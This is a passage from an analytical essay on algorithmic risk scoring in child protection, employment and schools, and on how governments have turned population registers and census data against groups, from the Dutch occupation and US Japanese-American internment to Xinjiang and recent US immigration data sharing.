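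If the officials offered help to the flagged families and no harm followed, they could not tell whether the help had worked or the prediction had been wrong. If they offered nothing, they would learn how accurate the prediction was, but the children it was right about would be left unprotected. Rhema Vaithianathan, the economist who had developed the model, also opposed observing the families without helping them. She thought past records had already shown how well the model predicted, and wanted a closely monitored trial of whether using it reduced abuse.

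McLean's *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study* describes opposing reviews that the ministry had requested from two academics. Nevil Pierse, a public health statistician, called the study an "excuse for inaction" on poverty and argued that it made little sense to restrict useful family services to those with high scores. Aron Shlonsky, a professor of social work, supported the study because services were scarce, but warned that prediction was pointless without effective services to follow it. After Tolley stopped the study, the ministry planned a much smaller test in which social workers would assess 20 old, anonymised cases with or without a score.

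### Gladsaxe and the missed dentist appointment

The employment office in Gladsaxe, a municipality near Copenhagen, often learned that a long-term unemployed woman was pregnant well before child protection staff did. Ratner and Schrøder, in *Ethical Plateaus in Danish Child Protection Services*, describe a 2017 plan to merge records on unemployment, substance abuse, earlier reports of concern and missed appointments with the dentist or health nurse. A caseworker would contact the families flagged by the model and offer voluntary help. The municipality's leaders thought this protected privacy because only the computer would process everyone's data.

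Gladsaxe needed an exemption from the privacy rules, which required citizens' consent to merge the data. The ministry liked the idea and refused the exemption because it wanted to change the law for all municipalities instead. In March 2018 the government included the method in its plan against what it called ghettos, as a way to find children of parents from countries with "other parenting traditions". The model was intended for offering help to mothers, but it became part of a policy aimed at minorities before it was finished. After an outcry over surveillance, several parties withdrew their support, and Gladsaxe shelved the model.

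A research team developed another Danish model to help caseworkers assess reports they had already received. *Failing Our Youngest* reports that auditors who obtained part of the model found inconsistent scores and discrimination by age. Two other municipalities, wary of the same controversy, tried software that only sorted emailed reports. None of the four projects became a working tool for making decisions about children.

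### When a family refuses

The Gladsaxe model shows how an offer of help can turn into surveillance. Eticas Foundation lists some of the points the model assigned: 3,000 for mental illness, 1,000 for a missed doctor's appointment, 500 for unemployment and 300 for a missed dentist's appointment. A doctor's appointment is an offer of help, so the model counted not taking up help as a sign of danger.

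Suppose a municipality contacts every family with 4,500 points. An unemployed mother with a mental illness has 3,500. She misses a doctor's appointment, which takes her to 4,500, and a caseworker calls to offer support. The mother declines. If the caseworker records this as another missed appointment, the mother's score rises to 5,500, although the municipality has learned nothing new about how she treats her child.

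Refusal might be some evidence of risk, since a parent with something to hide has a reason to keep caseworkers out. But so does a parent who is busy, distrusts officials or has read about the Dutch benefits scandal. Suppose 1,000 families receive an offer of help, 300 refuse, and 5% of those who refuse later harm a child, the same share as among those who accept. An authority that investigates every refusal will investigate 285 families that do no harm to find 15 that do. Parents will soon accept the offer for fear of an investigation, so it will no longer be voluntary.

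Accepting help has risks too. Danish welfare professionals must report children they are worried about, so a caseworker who visits to offer help may have to start a child protection case. An authority could remove much of the danger by deleting records of refusals and keeping the scores from child protection staff. But it could hardly tell its staff to ignore an injured child, so a family that lets a caseworker in still gives up some privacy.

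### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016 to help hotline staff decide whether to investigate a call. The tool combines a family's records into a score that estimates the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The worker and a supervisor make the decision, and hotline staff were less likely to follow a score when it was faulty. However, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) notes that the county's guidelines strongly encourage them to investigate the highest-scoring cases.

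It is hard to say whether a child-protection investigation counts as support or punishment, because investigators can arrange services for the family but can also start the process of removing a child. Protecting a child may mean overriding a parent, so a false positive can be a precaution for the child and also an accusation against the parent.

Much of the argument about the tool concerns race, and the two sides have made different comparisons. An Associated Press investigation published by the Pulitzer Center cited a study which found that, acting alone, the tool would have recommended investigating two-thirds of the Black children reported, against about half of the other children. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (GroupLens, 2022) explains that staff narrowed that gap by departing from the tool's recommendations. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein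 and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, and found that racial disparities in investigations, opened cases and removals had shrunk. Both results can be true, since staff using the score may treat families more equally than either staff without it or the score alone. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to develop the tool, so their finding deserves independent checking.

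Smaller disparities do not show that children are safer. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' early evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), reported that the tool and the policies around it may have slightly reduced accuracy on one measure.

The best evidence of benefit comes from a similar tool in another American county. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 cases. In some cases, the team deciding whether to investigate could see a score from 1 to 20. Children in those cases later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the others, although the teams investigated about the same share of families in both groups. Hospital records are a better test than removals because child protection staff do not create them. The trial belongs to a research programme that Vaithianathan and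 Putnam-Hornstein lead, but Grimon and Mills registered its design in advance.

The teams did not simply investigate more families with high scores. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams time searching through a family's history, which left more time to consider what had changed and whether a visit would do any good. Their simulations suggest that the algorithm alone would have done worse. Teams of about five people discussed each case, which may also have helped.

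Allegheny also runs Hello Baby, which offers three levels of support to parents of newborns and uses linked records to find those with the greatest need. New Zealand had planned something similar. *AI Mismatches* (2025) argues that Hello Baby needs only moderate accuracy to be useful, whereas an error by the screening tool can separate a family unjustly or leave a child in danger. The comparison supports the view that scoring families in order to help them is safer, provided that hotline staff never learn who turned the help down.

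### Support as rationing in Austria

Jobseekers face a different problem, because a low priority can deny them a training place. Austria's employment service, the AMS, developed a system that sorted people into groups with high, medium and low chances of finding work. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that each group had access to different support and funding. The service planned to concentrate expensive courses on the middle group, reasoning that people with good prospects would find work anyway and that courses did little for those with the worst. Someone wrongly placed in the high or low group could therefore miss a course that would have helped them.

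The data protection authority prohibited the system in August 2020, which led to five years of litigation over how much the score decided. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban because advisers had the final say. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment and sent the case back. IOE, an international employers' organisation, reports that the higher court considered the algorithm decisive in counselling. On 1 September 2025 the lower court again ruled for the service, finding that advisers had received training, interviewed each jobseeker before assessing them and could correct the result. The ruling had no practical effect, because the service had already had to delete its data and had abandoned the project (VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*).

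The courts asked who made the decision. A jobseeker who wanted a course might care more about whether the service was right that the course would not help her, and a prediction of her chances of finding work cannot show that.

### Who is at risk and what helps

A risk score estimates what will happen to someone. Choosing whom to help requires an estimate of how much the help would change it:

benefit = chance of the bad outcome without help − chance with help

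Suppose an employment office can give 100 people a course, and that it has three groups of jobseekers.

| Group | Out of work after a year without the course | Out of work after a year with it | Cases prevented per 100 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 80% | 76% | 4 |
| Medium risk | 50% | 30% | 20 |
| Low risk | 10% | 8% | 2 |

If the office used a perfectly calibrated score to give all 100 places to the high-risk group, the course would prevent four cases, while the same places in the medium-risk group would prevent 20. The course could just as easily help the high-risk group most. More accurate predictions would not show which group benefits more, so the office would have to compare similar people who did and did not take the course, ideally by allocating some places at random.

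Some people would still give the places to those at highest risk, because they think the worst-off have the strongest claim even when help achieves less for them. This view is defensible, but it is a judgement about fairness, and the agency should make it openly rather than treat it as a result of the score.

### A better model or more places

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume the aim is to find the worst-off, and ask whether an agency should spend money on improving its predictive model or on seeing more people. They measure success by recall, here the share of the worst-off whom the agency reaches. In the simplest version of their own model, outcomes and errors follow bell curves, and R² measures the quality of prediction, as in the American family survey.

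Suppose that 150 of 1,000 jobseekers will be out of work for more than a year, roughly the share in Germany. The model has an R² of 0.15, and the office can interview 150 people. Their formula gives these results.

| | People interviewed | Long-term unemployed reached, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Present system, R² of 0.15 | 150 | 48 |
| Better model, R² of 0.25 | 150 | 58 |
| Same model, more interviews | 250 | 70 |

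They call the gain from more capacity divided by the gain from better prediction the prediction-access ratio. Here it is 22 ÷ 10, or 2.2, so the office should pay for the extra interviews unless they cost more than about 2.2 times as much as the better model. Better prediction has the larger effect mainly when the existing model explains almost nothing or is already nearly perfect.

The researchers then used German administrative records covering 274,515 jobseekers and trained a model on past cases to predict how long each person would be out of work. Its R² was only 0.15. An office that interviewed the quarter of jobseekers with the longest predicted unemployment would have reached 56% of the long-term unemployed, against 25% if it had chosen people at random. To reach 75%, it would have had to interview about 40% of all jobseekers. A decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper reduced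 the share reached by only 1% to 8%, and an adviser could explain it to the jobseeker.

These results weaken the case for collecting more data on each person, but they concern only finding people. The calculation counts a jobseeker as a success once the office has interviewed him, whether or not the interview leads to a job. The assumption that false positives are harmless is also wrong if the service can cut the benefits of people who miss the interview, because the extra 100 invitations then put more people at risk of a penalty.

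### Wisconsin's dropout scores

For more than a decade, Wisconsin schools used scores meant only to help pupils. From 2012 the state's Dropout Early Warning System used more than 40 facts about each pupil, including test scores, race and family income, to estimate the chance of finishing high school on time. It labelled pupils as low, moderate or high risk and gave the results to school staff. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the scores of about 215,000 pupils with what happened to them.

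The system ranked pupils fairly well. Given one pupil who graduated on time and one who did not, it gave the first a better score 80% of the time. About 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and just under 70% of the high-risk group, so most pupils labelled high-risk were false positives. Two Black students wrote for The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) that the label does not motivate struggling students.

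The ranking also favoured White pupils. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, the system put White pupils' chances at about 35% and other pupils' at about 60%. Schools that started with the lowest scores would have helped White pupils first, although both groups were at equal risk and the state had introduced the system partly to narrow racial gaps. Being ranked at lower risk than White pupils would have protected the other pupils from a fraud investigation, but here it put them further back in the queue for help.

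Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the high-risk label helped pupils by comparing those just on either side of the cut-off. These pupils were almost identical apart from the label, so the label probably caused any jump in graduation at the cut-off. The researchers estimated that it raised on-time graduation by about five percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 12. A gain of five points would be impressive, but the data are also compatible with no effect. The method doesn't measure the effect on pupils far from the cut-off, who may have gained more or less.

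The state gave schools no set instructions for acting on a score and did not systematically record what help followed, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. As a result, nobody can say what schools did because of the label. By 2023 the state had good evidence about which pupils were likely to drop out but hardly any about how to prevent it. It withdrew the scores on 12 October that year and told districts to rely on local data.

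### Helping schools instead of scoring pupils

Perdomo and colleagues also trained a model that used only facts about schools and districts, such as their size, budget and average test scores, so every pupil in the same environment got the same score. The state labelled about 11% of pupils as high risk, so the researchers compared the 11% whom each model ranked as most at risk.

| Per 1,000 pupils selected | Model with individual data | Model with school and district data |
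|---|---|---|
| Would graduate on time anyway | 610 | 680 |
| Would not | 390 | 320 |
| Extra graduates if help adds five points | 50 | 50 |

The individual model found more pupils who would not graduate, but the last row is the same for both models. Perdomo and colleagues assume that help raises every pupil's chance of graduating by the same amount unless that chance is already close to 100%, so greater accuracy brings no benefit. The individual model would do better if tutoring worked much better for pupils at the highest risk, and the school model might do better if tutoring worked best for those just short of the standard.

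Selecting schools allows help that no one can give to a single pupil, such as smaller classes or better buildings. It also requires no file on any child, so pupils carry no label and officials have no refusals to record. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for a tenth of its dropouts, and officials had little need for machine learning to identify them.

Targeting schools works in Wisconsin because poor pupils are concentrated in a few urban districts, and Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming the same of a place like New York City. Targeting places can also be punitive, as with the Danish government's plan for "ghettos". Even in Wisconsin, about 10% of all pupils had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the individual model but were not in the school model's high-risk group. Most of these pupils attended better-resourced schools, where a counsellor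 was more likely to have time for them, but they would have depended on the counsellor noticing that they needed help.

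## How registers have been turned from counting people to finding them

Wisconsin could have chosen schools for extra help without creating a file on any pupil. A statistical office holds a file on nearly everyone and promises not to use the files to take action on any individual. This promise, called statistical confidentiality, allows researchers to link a whole country's tax, hospital and school records, and it has mostly held in peacetime. Several governments have broken or bypassed it to find particular people.

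The UN's Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, adopted by its Statistical Commission in 1994, require agencies to keep data on individuals strictly confidential and use them only for statistics (Principle 6). Under Recital 162 of the EU's data protection regulation, neither personal data held for statistics nor the results may support "measures or decisions regarding any particular natural person" (quoted in guidance from the UK's statistics authority, UKSA 2018). A recital only explains how to read a law and is not binding by itself, but the EU's separate regulation on European statistics contains a binding version of this rule.

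The rule's drawback is that a statistician in Oslo who noticed that a nurse had drawn unemployment benefit in a month when she earned a full wage would have to leave her alone, even though the welfare agency could lawfully find the same mismatch in its own files. Defenders of the rule usually argue that people will answer official questions honestly only if the answers cannot hurt them.

### The German census of 1983

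West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave that defence constitutional force. The government had planned a full census for 1983, with questions about religion, sources of income, rent and the journey to work, and fines for anyone who refused to answer. The court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) allowed the questions but struck down three rules on what officials could do with the answers.

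One rule let municipalities check the civil register against census forms and correct it. Another let statistical offices pass individual records, without names, to ministries and other authorities. A third let them pass similar records to municipalities for planning. A fourth rule, which let officials share records without names or addresses for research, survived.

Parliament had anticipated the objection, and the act barred officials from using census answers for measures against the person who gave them. The court found this protection inadequate because the registration offices had to share their data with other authorities, so nobody could foresee where a correction would end up. For example, a man registered at his mother's address might write truthfully on the census form that he lives with his girlfriend. The municipality corrects his address in the register and passes it on to other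 authorities. A benefits office then sees two adults at one address and reduces the girlfriend's benefit, although no official has used the census form itself against the man.

The court derived a right to "informational self-determination" from the constitution's protection of personality and human dignity. This right lets people decide, in principle, who learns what about them, although the state can restrict it through a clear and proportionate law. The judges argued that people who don't know what the authorities have recorded about them will avoid attracting attention, for instance by staying away from a demonstration. They also held that no data can be considered insignificant any longer, because linking records can give a trivial fact a new use.

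The judgment treats administrative and statistical data differently. When an authority collects data to administer taxes or benefits, the law must state the purpose in advance and forbid other uses, a rule known as purpose limitation. Statisticians can't name every purpose in advance, because a census also has to answer questions that arise later. The court therefore let them use the data for many purposes, on condition that they keep the records closed to other authorities, delete names and addresses as early as possible and make the data anonymous. A law that tried to serve both administration and statistics would, in the court's words, combine "what is generally incompatible".

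The judges also said they would have seen the census differently if officials could have linked it to other authorities' files, for example through a uniform personal identifier. The Nordic countries had used such identifiers since the 1960s. Germany held its census in 1987 under a revised law, and in 2021 its parliament decided to use the tax number as a common identifier across many registers.

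### How a statistical office keeps its data in

Denmark links its registers far more freely than the German judges wanted, so it depends heavily on controlling who can use the linked data. Statistics Denmark's *Data Confidentiality Policy* (2024) notes that the law sets no limit on linking registers for statistics or research, and sets out the restrictions on anyone who works with them.

Staff first replace each civil registration number with a meaningless serial number. The serial numbers differ between projects, so two research teams cannot use these numbers to combine their files. The data stay on Statistics Denmark's servers, and researchers log in from outside. *Remote access issues* explains that statistical offices moved towards such arrangements because they could not make detailed files safe enough to hand over, and researchers needed the detail.

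Statistics Denmark lets researchers take out results but not individual records. Its *Rules on transfer of analysis results* requires every cell of a table to cover at least three people, and sometimes five. It also forbids results from which a reader could work out a hidden number. For example, if one table shows that twelve people in a parish receive disability benefit, and another shows eleven for the parish without one farm, subtraction reveals that someone on the farm receives it. Software scans each file for anything resembling individual records. Staff then check the files it flags, files above one megabyte, files it cannot read and a random tenth of all files.

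These checks matter because the data have many users. *Improving access to microdata for researchers* (2025), a conference paper on the Danish system, counts more than 500 authorised institutions and 4,000 active users. Most users are researchers at universities and hospitals, but some work for ministries, consultancies and companies. A ministry is allowed to study benefit claimants through this system, but not to use the results to check on an individual claimant.

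Public authorities must give Statistics Denmark the personal records it needs, but the agency may not send them back, even to correct a mistake. If its staff work out a better estimate of who lives at an address, the municipality does not get it.

Parliament has made two exceptions. One law obliges Statistics Denmark to supply data for calculating what employers pay into a training fund. Another, from 2020, obliges it to give the public benefits administration data on how long people have worked, which determines whether they can retire early. Statistics Denmark told parliament both times that this conflicted with the purposes data protection rules allow. The second exception probably helps people who would otherwise struggle to document jobs from decades ago. It also shows that a parliament can open the statistical files by passing an ordinary law, and that the people whose records it opens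 may be the first to benefit.

### What separates life2vec from a scoring tool

The Danish researchers who built life2vec worked under these rules. Savcisens and colleagues write that using such a model for automated decisions about individuals or for profiling is "strictly disallowed". They extend the ban to extracting individual records that the model may have memorised, since a neural network can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data. They would allow summary statistics from its predictions to inform policy, but only after an audit of the model's fairness and of how well its predictions can be explained.

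In the model card, a document describing what a model is for, Savcisens and colleagues limit the intended users to academics based in Denmark and employees of Statistics Denmark. They rule out judgments about specific people, public release, and deployment in government or private institutions.

Turning a research model of this kind into a tool for scoring residents would require identified, current records and legal authority to use them in decisions about the people they describe. Life2vec learned from pseudonymous histories that ended in 2015, so each prediction is tied to a serial number and a past date. The Dutch register biographies are also protected, because Verhagen and colleagues cannot take individual data out of the secure environment of Statistics Netherlands.

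Technical skill is a much weaker barrier. The life2vec researchers have published their method, and in the Dutch birth challenge an ordinary decision-tree program did at least as well as a similar transformer. A tax or benefit agency already holds records that identify people, updates them every month, and often has the legal power to check claims. It could train a model on its own files without the statistical office's data, as Rotterdam and the Swedish social insurance agency did. The ban on using life2vec for decisions therefore protects the research data and people's trust in the statistical office, but it does not stop other parts of the state from scoring people.

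### The Dutch register under German occupation

The sociologist and former statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson have done much of the research on how governments misused population data. Their paper *The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001) lists ten cases in which such data contributed to major human rights abuses, or in which officials tried to build data systems that probably would have done so. Six of the ten are from the Holocaust.

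The Netherlands completed a comprehensive population register shortly before the war. In 1938 H. W. Methorst, the head of the statistical office, described a system that would follow each person "from cradle to grave", simplify municipal administration and help social research. Germany invaded in May 1940, and in January 1941 the occupiers ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to report to their municipality. By then J. L. Lentz, who ran the office of population registration, was adapting the general system into special registers of Jews and of Roma and Sinti. These registers and the identity cards that went with them helped the police find people for deportation.

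About 73% of Dutch Jews died, compared with 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. The Dutch register cannot explain the whole difference, because the three countries also differed in how the Germans governed them, how willingly the local police cooperated, and how easily a person could hide or cross a border.

Seltzer and Anderson avoid some of these problems by comparing two groups within the Netherlands. Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere who were living there had a lower death rate than Dutch Jews, although they had fewer local friends to hide them. Seltzer and Anderson argue that the best explanation is that many refugees avoided registration. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between countries, but it is not conclusive, because people who had already fled the Nazis once may also have been quicker to go into hiding.

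People tried to destroy the records once they understood the danger. In March 1943 members of the Dutch resistance set fire to the Amsterdam population register, but most of the cards survived. In April 1944 British aircraft bombed the building in The Hague that held copies of the identity card records, killing dozens of people who worked there or nearby. By then the Germans had deported most of the Jews they would deport from the Netherlands.

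Lentz was a highly regarded technician. Seltzer and Anderson found that, in the twentieth-century cases they studied, professional zeal and the chance to expand an office explained officials' cooperation better than ideology or fear did. They place the heads of the French and Norwegian statistical offices, René Carmille and Gunnar Jahn, in the same group, because both proposed large new data collections under German occupation or influence. Carmille's motives are disputed. He also worked for the resistance and died in Dachau in 1945.

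Rwanda's register had recorded each resident as Hutu or Tutsi since the Belgian colonial administration fixed those categories in the 1930s. When the genocide began in April 1994, local offices were still sending the capital monthly lists of births, deaths and moves, classified by ethnicity. The organisers used this information to plan and carry out killings. The register's contribution is less clear than in the Dutch case, and Seltzer and Anderson wrote in 2001 that historians had not yet worked out its role in detail.

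### The US census and Japanese Americans

The United States had no population register, but it had a census that asked about race and a long-standing promise to keep the answers secret. Anderson and Seltzer (2009), in *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*, trace the promise to companies, which would not report their output honestly if regulators could read the forms. A 1909 law protected companies' answers. Individuals had only a 1910 proclamation by President Taft, who said that the census had nothing to do with taxes or the army and that nobody could "be harmed in any way" by answering.

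The proclamation held until the First World War, when officials argued that it did not have the force of law and used answers from the 1910 census to prosecute men who had failed to register for the draft. In the 1920s the Census Bureau regularly gave the tax authorities children's ages so that they could tax businesses that employed child labour. The cause was sympathetic, but parents had given the ages for a census. In 1929 Congress passed a law forbidding any use of the answers "to the detriment" of the person concerned.

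That law came under pressure within ten years. In *Discussion*, a 2006 reply to a census official's account of these events, Anderson and Seltzer describe a 1939 proposal to give the FBI and military intelligence access to individual census forms. William Lane Austin, the census director, opposed it, and the government dropped it. Austin had to retire in 1941, and his successor, J. C. Capt, began working to lift the protection within days of taking over.

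Capt supported a bill in 1941 that passed the Senate and stalled in the House. A few days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December, he asked for an executive order instead, without success. He then arranged an amendment to the Second War Powers Act, which became law in March 1942 and let the commerce secretary share census records with other agencies for the war. In January 1942, while the old law was still in force, he had told an advisory committee that if the defence authorities wanted the names of missing people, "I would give them further means of checking individuals".

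The Bureau began helping the army before the law changed, without needing to supply names. It published tables on people of Japanese ancestry two days after Pearl Harbor. In January 1942 it supplied counts for small districts of West Coast cities, and from late February it lent the army a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick. It also provided maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each block. The army removed about 120,000 people, about two-thirds of them American citizens, from their homes and held most of them in camps.

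The government said the removals were a military necessity. J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, thought at the time that nobody had shown this, and a naval intelligence officer who had studied the West Coast community reached the same view. A commission set up by Congress concluded in the 1980s that the causes were "race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership".

For decades the US Census Bureau maintained that it had never handed over names. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* reports that Anderson and Seltzer disproved this in 2007. They found nothing in the Bureau's own files, but in the Commerce Department's they found a request from the treasury secretary, dated 4 August 1943, for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The Bureau answered within seven days. The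 New York Sun's *Census Bureau Aided Internment Of Japanese, Researchers Say* reports that the list had 76 people on it, while HeraldNet reports 79.

The Secret Service, which protects the president, cited a threat to justify the request. Seventeen months earlier, a Japanese American man on a train to an internment camp had told another passenger that they should have the "guts" to kill President Roosevelt. He had since entered hospital with schizophrenia. Seltzer thought the Bureau's speed suggested a well-established routine, but he and Anderson found no record of similar lists for other parts of the country. They found five later requests from the FBI and other agencies, none of which concerned Japanese Americans.

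The 1943 disclosure was legal at the time, and Congress restored the protection in 1947. The disclosure took 64 years to come to light. In 2000 Kenneth Prewitt, then the census director, apologised for the neighbourhood data, believing that no names had left the Bureau. After the discovery he said that nobody could claim this any longer.

### Finding a group without naming anyone

The block maps are a kind of data that confidentiality rules tend to miss. Seltzer and Anderson call it mesodata, meaning tables for areas so small that someone could use them to plan an operation on the ground. Mesodata fall between macrodata, such as a table for a whole state, and microdata, which describe individuals.

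Suppose a city of 120,000 people has 2,000 blocks with 60 residents each, and 1,500 residents belong to a minority. A published table shows that 900 of them live on just 20 blocks. Soldiers who go to those blocks will find 1,200 people, including the 900 minority residents. By the measures used for fraud models, this search has a precision of 75% and a recall of 60%. The table contains no names, and a count of 45 minority residents on a block can be published under a rule that requires at least three people per cell. Such rules stop a reader from learning something about one person, but they don't stop anyone from using the table to find a group that lives close together.

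The problem returned after the attacks of September 2001. The Census Bureau gave the Department of Homeland Security counts of Arab Americans by postcode and detailed ancestry. The department said it needed them to choose languages for airport signs, an explanation that Anderson and Seltzer call "patently absurd". The Bureau replied, correctly, that the figures were already public. For that reason its part was smaller than in 1942, but confidentiality law also offers no protection against such a use.

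The surest protection is not to collect sensitive information. A French law of 1978 banned storing computer data that revealed a person's racial origins, religion or political opinions. Seltzer and Anderson note that some advocates for minorities are among the strongest opponents of this approach, because they need the figures to prove discrimination. Reporters could compare the errors of Sweden's social insurance model for people with foreign and Swedish backgrounds only because somebody had recorded those backgrounds.

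Other safeguards keep the information but make it harder to use against people. A survey of a sample cannot supply a list of everyone in a group. Statisticians can swap a few answers between records, which barely changes the totals. One survey team kept respondents' names and answers in separate files, and stored the file linking them in a foreign country, beyond the reach of domestic courts. A population register cannot use most of these methods, because the administration needs it to be complete and correct for each person.

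Seltzer and Anderson consider legal protection effective in normal times but unreliable in a crisis, when a government can repeal or ignore it. Their American cases support this view. The census director offered to bypass the census law even before Congress suspended it in 1942. They are more hopeful about professional norms, which staff can appeal to when the law fails. Austin is a good example, though he lost his job.

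### Lists and models

In all these cases the authorities were looking for people whose group was already on record. The Dutch register recorded who had Jewish grandparents, and the 1940 census recorded who was Japanese. Officials could have done the same work with card indexes, and in the Netherlands they largely did. A model is useful to a persecuting state mainly when the records do not show who belongs to a group and officials want to infer it.

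Suppose two countries each have one million people, including a minority of 10,000. One government has a register that records who belongs to the minority, with a few mistakes. The other never recorded this, but trains a model on surnames, birthplaces, neighbourhoods and relatives to predict who belongs.

| | Register that records membership | Model that infers membership |
|---|---|---|
| Members found | 9,500 | 8,000 |
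| Members missed | 500 | 2,000 |
| Others wrongly identified | 100 | 49,500 |
| Precision | 99% | 14% |

The model in this example finds 80% of the minority's members and wrongly identifies only 5% of everyone else, yet six out of seven people it picks out do not belong to the minority. Deleting a sensitive entry from a register therefore helps protect the group, because anyone who wants a list has to rely on guesses, but it does not make the group safe. A government that doesn't mind harming people outside the group could act on the guesses anyway, and one with more informative records, such as family ties, would make fewer mistakes.

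An error in a list is also easier to challenge than an error in a prediction. A man whom the Dutch register wrongly recorded as Jewish could look for his grandparents' baptism certificates, and some people escaped deportation by proving their ancestry or forging evidence of it. Someone whom a model picks out because he resembles other people has no document that would refute the prediction. A benefit claimant has the same difficulty with a risk score, but the consequences are far less severe.

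The inferred category need not exist outside the system. Whether a person has a Japanese grandparent is a matter of fact, but the authority that calls people "untrustworthy" decides what the word means.

### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

The police in Xinjiang, the region of north-western China where most Uyghurs live, use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It combines identity records with data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits, and flags people for officers to investigate. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the mobile app that officers use with the system. It found that the app directed officers to 36 types of people, including those who had stopped using a smartphone, rarely spoke to their neighbours or used an unusual amount of electricity.

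None of this is illegal, and much of it uses simple rules rather than machine learning. The electricity rule works like anomaly detection in welfare. In Haryana, high electricity bills were among the reasons for cancelling ration cards, while elsewhere the same kind of data can lead to a police interrogation.

According to leaked documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019, the platform reported 24,412 suspicious people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them (64%) to what they called education and training, and placed another 706 in criminal detention. No outcome could show a flag to be wrong, as when a welfare inspector finds that a flagged claim was correct, because the authorities decided both what was suspicious and what the suspicion meant.

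China presents its policy as a response to terrorism, after attacks killed many civilians in the years up to 2014. It describes the camps as vocational training centres, and in December 2019 the regional government said that everyone in them had "graduated". The Chinese embassy in London called the leaked documents fabricated. Human Rights Watch later examined a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang, and found that the platform had flagged many of them for lawful behaviour, such as studying the Quran or repeatedly switching off a phone. The UN human rights office concluded in August 2022 that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity.

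The platform draws on far more than a population register. The register supplies the identity number, which lets the police link a checkpoint scan, a phone and an electricity meter to the same person. The German judges had this kind of linkage in mind when they said they would have judged their census differently if such an identifier had existed.

### Tax and health records in American immigration enforcement

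In the United States, the recent dispute has been about administrative records rather than the census. On 20 March 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to eliminate "information silos", with the stated purpose of stopping waste, fraud and abuse. It directed agencies to give his designated officials access to all their unclassified records, and to seek data from state programmes that receive federal money. In June, the Supreme Court let staff of the Department of Government Efficiency use Social Security records while a lawsuit over their access continued.

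The government also began to use records to find immigrants for deportation. In April 2025 the tax agency (IRS) agreed to share addresses with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Many people without legal status pay income tax, and for decades the IRS had encouraged this on the understanding that their returns were confidential. The government relied on an exception in tax law for criminal investigations. It said ICE was investigating people who had stayed after being ordered to leave, which can be a crime.

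The exception requires investigators to supply the taxpayer's name and address when they ask, so a request resembles a factual check on someone whose rough location the agency already knows. Without this condition, agencies could use the tax files to look up where people live. In the summer of 2025, ICE asked about some 1.28 million people, and the IRS gave it addresses for about 47,000 of them.

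In November 2025 Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, a federal judge in Washington, suspended the IRS's sharing of addresses with ICE. In February 2026 she found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,700 times, mostly by disclosing addresses when ICE had not supplied a proper one. But that same month, in a separate case, an appeals court in Washington declined to block the sharing.

The health records come from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. In 2025 the health department gave immigration authorities data on enrollees in several states, then agreed to give ICE access to records on about 79 million people. The department said it wanted to ensure that only people entitled to Medicaid received it. Immigrants without legal status cannot normally enrol, but the files include their addresses because Medicaid pays for their emergency care and some states use their own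 money to cover them.

Twenty states sued, and in August 2025 Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in San Francisco, barred ICE from using their data. He pointed out that ICE had told the public since 2013 that it would not use information from health coverage applications for immigration enforcement. In late December he allowed the authorities to share basic details, such as the addresses of people in the country unlawfully, because immigration law entitles ICE to information about where such people are. He continued to protect medical information and the records of citizens and permanent residents.

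The Medicaid promise and Taft's 1910 proclamation both told people that their answers would not harm them, but neither was a law. A statute protected the tax records, which gave Kollar-Kotelly something firmer to enforce. People affected by the tax and Medicaid agreements learned of them within months and could go to court, whereas the Japanese Americans on the 1943 list had no way to know about it.

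A sick person who fears that a hospital visit will reveal her address may stay away, and a worker with the same fear may stop filing tax returns. The German court predicted this effect for the census, where it would make the statistics worse. With Medicaid and income tax, it would also leave illness untreated and reduce revenue. The records would then show less accurately where immigrants live, making them less useful to the government for finding people.

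### A British research project and a Danish bill

Britain's Ministry of Justice has worked on predicting who will commit murder. The campaign group Statewatch obtained documents on the Homicide Prediction Project and published its findings in April 2025. The ministry, which had renamed the project "Sharing data to improve risk assessment", said it was only for research, to better understand the risk that people on probation would commit serious violence. The ministry also said it had used data only on people with at least one conviction. Statewatch read the agreement with the police as also covering people without convictions, including victims of domestic violence, and as covering markers of mental illness and self-harm.

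Murder is rarer than benefit errors, so low precision is a worse problem. If 100 of 240,000 people on probation will kill someone within a year, and a model identifies 80 of them while wrongly flagging only 1% of the others, about 3% of the people it flags would kill someone that year. Such a flag might justify an extra conversation with a probation officer, but hardly a return to prison.

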